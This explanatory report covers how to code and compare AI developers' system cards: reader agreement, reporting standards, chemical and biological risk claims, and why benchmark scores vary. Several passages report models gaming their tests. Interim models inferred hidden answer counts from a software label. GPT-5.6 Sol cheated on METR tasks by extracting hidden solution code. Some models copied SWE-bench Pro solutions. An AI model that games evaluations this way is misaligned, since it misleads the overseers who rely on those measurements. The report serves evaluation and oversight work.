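Readers need rules for borderline cases. A number without a description of the test stays at "asserted", because readers can't tell what it measures. A conclusion gets no higher code than the weakest result it depends on. If a company bases a conclusion that a model is safe on one checkable test and one bare assertion, the conclusion is also coded "asserted".

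The highest code needs the strictest rule, since developers often mention outside testers in general terms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch announcement, names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, says it had ten business days of access and examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its work cannot raise the code of a claim about biological weapons.

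METR also discloses that it drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Under the rule used here, text that an outsider has signed off on or published itself counts as the outsider's own account, with a note about the editing. A developer's paraphrase of an outside test is coded only as "result given".

The scale does not rate the quality of a test. For example, OpenAI has retired one of its biology tests, in which a model had to pick the protein designs that would bind to a target. Each question had five candidates and one right answer, but the number of right answers was meant to be hidden from the model. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this number from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". A score from this test would still count as "result given", though it would be poor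 evidence of biological skill.

#### Not mentioned, not done and not applicable

Recording an evaluation as "not done" rather than "not mentioned" makes a claim about what happened at the company, not just about the documents, so it needs separate evidence, such as METR's statement that it did not assess whether Opus 5.5 has particular alignment properties. An omission from a card is not enough, because the result may be in a confidential document. The AI Research Center suggests that developers state publicly which kinds of information they have withheld, so that readers can tell an undisclosed finding from an evaluation that nobody performed.

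"Not applicable" means the question does not fit the case. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package genetic material, and OpenAI compares the model's score with that of a freely available protein model. If the codebook includes a question about how many human experts took the test for comparison, the answer is "not applicable" because the comparison was with another model, and OpenAI has not omitted anything.

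Merging these answers distorts the totals. Suppose a codebook has 20 questions. In its system card, a developer reports results for 8, is silent on 5, and says it did not run the tests for 2. The other 5 do not apply. The developer has reported results for 8 of the 15 applicable questions, or 53%. If a reader counted all 12 other answers as missing results, the share would fall to 40% because the total would include the 5 questions that do not apply. How much a reader may infer from silence is a separate question, which can be discussed only if silence has its own code.

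### The second reader and Cohen's kappa

A second reader codes the same saved documents, using the same list of claims and codebook, without seeing the first reader's codes. Comparing the two sets of codes shows whether the written rules, rather than the first reader's habits, produced them. The developer's name is hard to hide from the second reader because the model's name appears on almost every page.

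Two people will agree on some items by luck. If both code nearly everything as "asserted", they will agree most of the time even if neither has read carefully. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure in 1960 that corrects for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both readers gave the same code. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random in the proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 when the readers agree on every item, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

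Suppose two readers check 50 items and answer yes or no to the question "Does the developer give a result?"

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Reader A: no | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The two readers agree on 40 of the 50 items, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.80. Each says yes to 35 items (70%) and no to 15 (30%). By chance, both would say yes 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and no 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the expected agreement, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the readers achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

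By a common convention from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate". That label should not be given much weight here, because with only 50 items an approximate 95% interval for this kappa runs from 0.26 to 0.79. If the same two readers coded another 50 items, their kappa could easily fall in a different band.

Kappa also depends heavily on how common each answer is. If the two readers had both said yes to 40 items and disagreed on the other 10, with each saying yes to five of those, they would still have agreed on 80%. But each would have said yes 90% of the time, so the expected agreement would be 0.82 and kappa about −0.11. Publishing only one of these figures would hide the contrast between high raw agreement and low kappa, so it is best to publish the whole table.

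The 95% agreement in the Hugging Face study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues is a rough illustration. They kept 1,394 of 2,000 cards, or about 70%. If their two coders had made a yes-or-no choice and each had said yes that often, the expected agreement would again be 0.58 and kappa would be about 0.88.

Weighted kappa suits the six-code scale better because it gives less weight to a disagreement between neighbouring codes than to one between "not mentioned" and "confirmed". "Not applicable" has no place in that order, so it needs a separate calculation.

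The readers should calculate kappa before they discuss their answers, since a later figure would reflect the discussion. They then go through the disagreements and ask a third reader to settle any they cannot resolve. Many disagreements come from unclear rules. If one reader counts a chart without numbers as a result and the other does not, the codebook needs a rule for such charts, and both readers should recode every earlier item it affects. They should publish their original codes along with the settled ones.

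High agreement between readers shows that the codebook is clear, but it is not evidence that the document is true. On 3 September, any two careful readers would have coded OpenAI's HealthBench figures for Astra as "result given", but OpenAI replaced those figures 19 days later because of a faulty configuration.

### STREAM, a ready-made codebook

Readers of chemical and biological evaluations can take some of their questions from a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published it and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is meant both for developers writing up their tests and for outsiders who want to know whether a report contains enough detail to assess those tests. It comes with a three-page template.

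Its criteria fall into six groups. The table puts a typical question from each in simplified form and applies it to OpenAI's virology test.

| Group | Typical question | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which step towards a weapon would this ability help with, and what score would matter? | Laboratory troubleshooting, which OpenAI considers a main obstacle for novices. The threshold is 31% |
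| Construction of the test | How many questions are there, who wrote them and how does the developer score them? | 322 questions by virologists. A reply earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one |
| Elicitation | Which version did the developer test, and how hard did it try to bring out the ability? | Part. Astra refuses some questions. OpenAI refers to prompting and scaffolding (software around the model) for its tests in general |
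| Performance | What was the score, and how certain is it? | 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct |
| Baseline | How well do people do? | 36 virology experts had a mean score of 22.1% |
| Interpretation | What did the developer conclude, and what would change its mind? | The result contributed to a "High" classification, which further laboratory studies might change |

A reader can check some of these entries with arithmetic. Astra scored 41.36% on another OpenAI test, which has 108 questions about published laboratory protocols. That equals 44.7 correct answers, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit. Three runs with 134 correct answers out of 324 would produce this score. A codebook based on STREAM can include an entry for the number of runs, because a difference of two or three points means little without it.

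STREAM covers the reporting of capability tests, mainly benchmarks with fixed questions. It is little help in judging whether a company's filters work or whether managers followed the safety policy, so a reader coding Anthropic's claim about biological safeguards has to add questions. Like the scale of support, STREAM rates the report, not the model's danger, so a developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a very dangerous model.

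### Language models as coders

Coding several 200-page documents twice takes weeks, so readers may want to use a language model. The evidence from other kinds of text is encouraging but mixed. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reports that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles, for instance by topic, more accurately than paid crowd workers, by about 25 percentage points on average. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) reports that GPT-4's performance on 27 labelling tasks taken from published social science depended strongly on the dataset and the task.

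Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these studies, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The advice to validate still applies, because neither study tested anything like a system card. A tweet is short and complete, whereas a claim in a card may depend on a footnote or on a definition in another document.

Charts are a particular problem for programs that receive only the extracted text. In the section of the Astra card on AI research skills, OpenAI writes that the model "performs strongly" at optimising low-level programs for its hardware and puts the results in a chart. Such a program would code this as "asserted", though a person looking at the page might code it as "result given". These errors would bias comparisons between developers, because a company that puts its scores in charts would look less open than one that writes them in sentences.

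A basic precaution is to have the model quote the exact passage that supports each code. Software can then catch invented quotations by checking whether each passage occurs in the saved file. A code of "not mentioned" has no passage to check, so a person should search the document for every question the model coded that way.

The reader also needs an error rate. Suppose a model codes 1,000 claims, labelling 300 "result given" and 700 something else. A person codes a random 100 from each group without seeing the model's answers, and finds that "result given" is correct for 80 claims in the first sample and 5 in the second. The corrected total is 300 × 0.80 + 700 × 0.05 = 275. The model's total of 300 is close to this only because its errors partly cancel out, with about 60 claims wrongly included and about 35 wrongly left out. The person should draw separate samples for each developer, because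 the error rate for one company's cards may be much higher than the rate for the whole collection.

Two runs of the same model do not count as two independent readers, because they share the same training and tend to misread the same passages. A high kappa between them mostly shows that the model is consistent. It is also unwise to use Claude as the only coder of Anthropic's cards, or a GPT model as the only coder of OpenAI's, because outsiders cannot easily rule out a bias in favour of the maker. A practical approach is for a model to find the relevant passages and propose codes, while two people independently code a random sample and every claim that matters to the conclusion.

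### Two cards on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Both companies divide this risk into two levels. Anthropic's CB-1 level relates to making non-novel weapons and CB-2 to making novel ones. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

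The texts coded here are the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card and the part of the Astra card on biological and chemical capabilities. The codes are not a basis for ranking the models or the companies, because the texts are of different kinds and the companies used different tests and thresholds.

#### Claude Opus 5.5

| Claim in the executive summary | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities | Asserted | Anthropic writes that it "treats" the model this way, which is a decision and may be a precaution |
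| It does not have CB-2 capabilities | Asserted | The reasons rest on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations | Asserted | No tests or scores, and no definition of "modestly" |
| In multi-turn testing, it improved in conversations about biological weapons | Asserted | The summary names a kind of test and a direction, with no method or figure |
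| It has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Asserted | No description, and Fable 5's safeguards changed in August |

An executive summary is meant to state conclusions, so it is normal for its claims to receive identical codes. Methods and scores belong in the card's chapters, and a complete reading would code each claim again there and keep the higher code. The codes above show the risk of citing only the summary, as journalists and busy officials often do.

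The CB-2 claim is the most consequential of the five. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 had weaknesses that disqualified it from CB-2, that Opus 5.5 performed similarly, and that Opus 5.5 did not improve on "several" of those weaknesses. The argument is reasonable in form but only as strong as the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1. The word "several" also leaves open whether Opus 5.5 improved on the other weaknesses, and whether those that remained would be enough to disqualify it.

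Outsiders have questioned the earlier judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the newest automated CB-2 test its authors knew of dated from the Claude Opus 4.8 card of May 2026. It encourages Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, expand its human-run evaluations and commission independent risk assessments. The claim about Opus 5.5 therefore relies on a disputed judgement, and the summary does not mention the dispute. The review does not show that Anthropic was wrong about either model.

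Taken alone, the summary supports the conclusion that by 22 September Anthropic had judged Opus 5.5 to be at CB-1 and below CB-2, had given the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1 as a main reason, and had told the public that it was deploying the model with expanded biological safeguards. A regulator could hold the company to each of these statements. The summary does not establish that the model cannot help with a novel weapon.

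#### GPT-6 Astra

| Claim in the capabilities section | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scores 55.78% on virology troubleshooting, above the 31% threshold | Result given | Test, score and threshold are all there, but not the model's answers |
| Three of the four tests for High are above their thresholds | Result given | True of the published scores only if refusals count as correct |
| None of the four current tests for Critical reaches its threshold | Result given | Three tests use unpublished data, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary |
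| SecureBio measured a record 57.8% on its own virology test | Result given | An outside result in OpenAI's words |
| Astra belongs at High for chemical as well as biological risk | Asserted | OpenAI lists no chemical test and uses the biological tests for the whole category |

The second claim depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra declined some questions because OpenAI had trained it to, and the company counted these refusals as correct to get an upper limit on what the model could do. With or without this adjustment, Astra scores above the threshold for two tests and below the threshold for another. The remaining test, on practical laboratory knowledge, has 60 questions and a threshold of 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra's raw score of 63.33% (38 correct answers) is below the threshold. Counting 16 refusals or evasive answers as correct raises the score to 90% (54 answers), which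 is above it.

Astra would have needed to answer 10 of those 16 questions correctly to reach the threshold. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16. OpenAI's reading is therefore plausible, unless the questions Astra refused were also much harder for it. A reader who ignored the adjustment would report that Astra scored above the threshold on only two of the four tests.

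The virology scores show how much the choice of adjustment can matter. Astra's raw score is 55.8% and OpenAI's adjusted score is 63.1%. SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which would change OpenAI's result to about 60.2%. SecureBio's own figure, from a pre-release version of Astra, is 57.8%. That is close enough to make OpenAI's result more credible, but the reader gets the figure from OpenAI's card, so it keeps the code "result given" until SecureBio's own account supports it.

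The evidence against the Critical level is weaker than the evidence for High, even though both have the same code. OpenAI warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on capability, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. A score above a threshold therefore shows that the model can do the task, while a score below it may only show that the tester did not find the best method. OpenAI reduced this problem by testing a helpful-only version on three of the four tasks, which also fell short.

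The thresholds are uncertain. On the virus-shell test, Astra scored 0.528 and the threshold was 0.600, so a threshold of 0.500 would have reversed the result. For the other three tests, OpenAI set the thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and says setting them is difficult. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

Taken alone, this part of the card supports two conclusions, both based on OpenAI's account: Astra beat the estimated 80th percentile of experts on two written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, even with its refusals counted as failures, and it fell short of four preliminary thresholds for designing novel biological threats. This evidence does not show that a novice with Astra could succeed in a laboratory, and OpenAI describes the High classification as precautionary. On chemical weapons, this part of the card shows only that OpenAI decided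 to apply the same classification.

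## Why developers' own test results are hard to compare

Two system cards can both receive the code "result given" for the same benchmark even when their scores are not comparable. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, but a score also depends on many choices about how to run the test, and developers make those choices differently.

| Part of a score | What a reader needs to know |
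|---|---|
| Task set | Which release of the benchmark, and whether the tester left any tasks out |
| Harness | What tools and memory the surrounding software gave the model |
| Elicitation | Which prompts the tester used, and how much reasoning and time it allowed |
| Attempts | Whether the model had one try at each task or several |
| Safeguards | Whether filters were on, and whether the model was trained to refuse |
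| Scoring rule | Whether unfinished work earns credit, and how refusals and rule-breaking count |
| Grader | Whether a program, a person or another model judged the answers |
| Checkpoint | Which saved version of the model the tester used |

Even if each of the eight parts had only two reasonable settings, there would be 256 (2⁸) ways to run the same test. Results from 2026 show how much some of these choices can change a score.

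### Harness and reasoning effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and the score measures the player's efficiency relative to that of people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives two headline scores for Astra on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

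The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which works the same way for every developer's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so they fit in the model's memory. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

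| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 35.9 points. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. The harness's effect depends on the other settings, so a reader cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

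OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the two memory features. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol repeatedly had to relearn the game. OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that favour its own models, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

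OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a table that lists 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for Sol. A footnote states that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, but not that Sol's score came from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and admits that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without a caveat. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8% but well below 99.9%.

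ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator assessing systemic risk should usually give more weight to the result from whichever harness draws out more of the model's ability, because a determined user will not choose settings that limit the model's memory. The Standard harness is safer for ranking two companies' models, though it may suit one company's models better than the other's.

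### Attempts and safeguards

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If each of Sol's attempts had the same independent chance of success on every task, Sol would have solved about 96% within four attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). The real figure is much lower because Sol tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. If one developer reports single attempts and another reports the best of four, readers therefore can't convert one score into the other.

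Safeguards can change a comparison even more. OpenAI ran models through computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and measured how often something went wrong:

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Automatic review is an additional check on the model's actions. Sol's rate is about nine times Astra's when neither model has this check, and a little over twice Astra's when both do. The first comparison is better evidence about the models, and the second is better evidence about the product. Comparing Astra with the check to Sol without it would greatly exaggerate the difference.

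Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are another example because they are the same model with different levels of safeguards. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, were 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The gap of 5.1 points must come from the safeguards or from variation between runs.

OpenAI's launch table does not always keep such configurations apart. In the columns for Fable, the scores on two tests come from Mythos. In a third test, on health questions, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 to answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused, so the score listed for Fable 5.1 partly reflects another model's answers. OpenAI discloses this in footnotes, which many readers will not see once someone has copied the table into a news story. OpenAI also notes that the Sol it tested differs slightly from the version people use in ChatGPT's chat mode.

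### Partial credit and the choice of grader

The benchmark OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can complete long tasks on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim when the evidence is spread over several programs. The paper that introduced it, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), describes 108 tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

The paper reports two scores for each model. The full-completion score counts only tasks that the model finishes entirely. The partial score also gives credit for intermediate checkpoints, which average about 27 per task.

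| Model and setting | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% |

With several actions per step, Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 on full completion but narrowly loses to it on partial credit. A developer could truthfully claim the lead for either model by choosing the scoring rule. The number of actions per step accounts for 4.3 points of Opus 4.7's full-completion score but makes almost no difference to its partial-credit score.

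Whether a test should count only completed attacks or also give credit for partial progress depends on the risk. Full completion is more relevant when a model acts alone, because an unfinished attack may achieve nothing. Partial progress can also be dangerous when a model helps a skilled person, who may be able to finish the attack.

The number of runs is unclear from the percentages, as it is in OpenAI's test on laboratory protocols. No whole number of the 108 tasks gives 20.6%, so XLANG Lab may have averaged several runs or left out a task.

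Published OSWorld 2.0 scores come from at least three different setups. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra. The nearest figure in the June paper is 54.8%, not 20.6%, which is a different kind of score. Even the 72.6% and 54.8% come from different tests, because OpenAI used the August release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI also says that its scores for Claude come from the official settings, not from the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1.

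Outside researchers vary the setup too. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used the June release of OSWorld 2.0 but let its agent type commands directly as well as use the mouse and keyboard. Qwen3.7-Plus served as the agent, the grader and the simulated user who answers the agent's questions, whereas XLANG Lab had used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last two roles. A model may grade its own work too generously. In OSWorld 2.0, a model's judgement determines only about 11.5% of the available credit, which limits the effect on partial scores. The effect on full completion could be larger, because a single checkpoint can decide whether a task counts as complete.

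Readers also depend on developers to describe the grading correctly. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. In a correction of 25 June, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this change was not yet in place when it produced the published scores. Before the correction, even a careful reader would have coded the wrong grading method.

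### When the model breaks the rules of the test

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

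The estimate depends almost entirely on what the cheating counts as:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same recorded attempts by the same model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put it far above both.

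Each scoring rule has a weakness. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success measures a different skill from the one the task was meant to test. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers using the same scoring rule could still get different results.

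METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If a system card quoted only "11.3 hours" alongside that conclusion, a reader would probably assume the number was the main reason for it.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. The model has to write a feature, and hidden tests check whether the code works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark that models had partly seen in training. OpenAI then examined SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation.

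OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI checked the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and the count of broken tasks was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

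Some hidden tests lower scores by requiring details that the instructions never mentioned, so working code fails. Others raise scores by checking only part of the feature, so incomplete code passes. The engineers found incomplete checking to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and the researcher.

The best published score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means the model solved about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105. In some cases, good code may have happened to pass an unreasonable test. Other passes may come from weak tests or from solutions the model had seen before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI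 coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

The faults in SWE-bench Pro can distort the ranking of models as well as their scores, because a model that has memorised a project's code, or can look it up, gains most from the tasks that an honest programmer could not pass. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and so is not a neutral judge of it, though its audit contradicts its own earlier advice. A lead of a few points on SWE-bench Pro is weak evidence that one developer's model writes better software than another's.

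### How common the problem is

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined how well organisations report test results in general. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed 12 practitioners, and listed what a report should contain. They also combined existing databases of test results, benchmarks and models, and checked the records automatically. On 4 June 2026, their collection had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

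Their main findings have different denominators:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric |
| Only one party has reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| Parties' scores differ by more than 5% | 7.2% | The pairs that several parties reported, about 900 |
| Organisations' scores differ by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 groups of results from several organisations on the same metric |

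For most tests, the basic settings are the maximum length of the model's output and the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. For tests in which a model uses tools, Reuel and colleagues also look for the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. For 180 model–benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% on average.

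A field in the collection may be empty even though the developer disclosed the setting, because a setting given in a footnote or an appendix may not have been entered in the database. There may also have been nothing to report, since some reasoning models do not let users choose a temperature. Anyone coding a system card should therefore look for these settings in the card itself rather than assume that 96.5% of cards lack them.

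The percentages in the last two rows of the table have different denominators. The 7.2% is a share of the roughly 900 pairs that had results from several parties, which comes to about 65 pairs. The 51.9% is a share of the 181 groups in which scores on the same metric could be compared, of which 94 diverged. At least 700 of the pairs apparently had no such group, and they count as pairs without a divergence even though nobody could check. The 51.9% is therefore the more useful figure, but it applies to a small and unusual part of the collection and does not mean that half of all published scores diverge.

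"More than 5%" means more than 5% of the metric's full range, or five percentage points for a score between 0% and 100%. Some differences are far larger. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. Others fall below the threshold, such as the difference between Anthropic's own score for Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which TechSpot reports as 42%, and the 44.5% in OpenAI's launch table.

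Some of the divergence may come from errors in matching names. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples by hand, their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. The software can report a false disagreement if it treats two versions of a test as one, or miss a real disagreement if it treats one test as two. Reuel and colleagues cite Llama 3.2, which has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on the same benchmark, but the model comes in several sizes, so the two organisations that reported the scores may well have tested different sizes. The researchers' collection of results is also skewed towards English-language tests and the largest models, and includes only results that someone submitted or that software collected.

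Finally, the 5% threshold does not account for chance. Two extra correct answers on a 30-question test could be luck, but they raise the score by 6.7 points, which is enough to count as a divergence. Luck would be a very unlikely explanation for a 6.7-point difference on a 3,000-question test.

### Ten runs are too few for a ranking

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have few runs because each run is long and expensive. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has models attack a simulated computer network. One model completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and another in 3 of 10. Another ten runs of each might reverse the order, even though the first model succeeded twice as often.

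A confidence interval shows how uncertain each result is. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of runs, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Six successes in ten runs give an interval of about 31% to 83%, and three in ten give about 11% to 60%. The two intervals overlap from about 31% to 60%.

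Two models can really differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test starts from the total of 9 successes in 20 runs. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The result is therefore quite compatible with equally capable models, but it does not show that they are equal, because ten runs of each would miss many real differences. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, a tester would need roughly 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

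These numbers are less of a problem when the question is about one model. If a company's threshold is whether its model can complete the attack at all, even the lower result shows that the model meets it, since it succeeded three times. The numbers do not show that the model is more capable than a competitor's.

### Risk levels do not match either

Developers' conclusions are also hard to compare. On biological and chemical risk, Astra is at OpenAI's High level and Opus 5.5 is at Anthropic's CB-1. Each is the lower of two levels in its scheme, but this does not establish that High is equivalent to CB-1 or Critical to CB-2.

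OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 have different criteria. Anthropic's levels depend on whether the weapon is novel, but a model can reach Critical without a novel weapon by completing the full engineering cycle on its own. A model that could produce a known pathogen this way might therefore reach Critical but not CB-2.

OpenAI uses the same two words for other kinds of risk. It classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and METR considered whether Sol was Critical in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's CB levels cover only chemical and biological weapons. Saying that Astra "reached Critical" while Opus 5.5 "stayed below CB-2" would therefore compare cybersecurity risk with chemical and biological weapons risk.

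Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5, like Opus 5.5, partly by comparison with an earlier model. In the Opus 5 card, it reasons from the model's overall capability, which is no greater than Claude Fable 5's, and from its earlier judgement that Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of Fable 5's own card, which had called that risk "low", to match the rest of the document. A table comparing companies by these labels would have changed that day, although neither the model nor the assessment had.

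Developers could make results easier to compare by testing competitors' models against their own thresholds, but safeguards interfere with these tests. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life sciences tests because the models refused most of the questions. To measure their capabilities in this area, a tester would need a version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic decides who gets access to one.

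### Comparisons that still work

Readers can compare which tests developers report, because this does not depend on the harness or the scoring rule. For example, they can check whether two system cards both include a test of virology troubleshooting or only one does. They can also compare how well each developer describes its method. These comparisons can show where a regulator would need to ask for more information, but not which model is safer.

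Comparing a developer's new model with its predecessor is also reasonable if the setup stays the same. Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, so the improvement is real on that test. But a fixed setup can still put one model at a disadvantage. In an OpenAI test on recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, but OpenAI explains that a limit of 300 turns had held Sol back. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduced Astra's score from about 7 times Sol's to about 3.4 times.

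To compare models from two companies, a tester must run both itself under conditions it publishes. It should also check its setup first. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that CAIS reproduced the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4 before testing current models on the benchmark. CAIS also documented its hardware, which can affect coding results. Reproducing earlier scores does not repair the faulty tasks, but it makes a poor score less likely to come from a mistake in the tester's software.

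Developers can make their results easier to compare without giving anyone access to their models. One inexpensive way is for each to run the same openly available model through its own test setup and publish the score. If that model scored 50% at one company and 65% at another, readers would know that the setups differ widely, though they could not simply subtract 15 points from the second company's other results.

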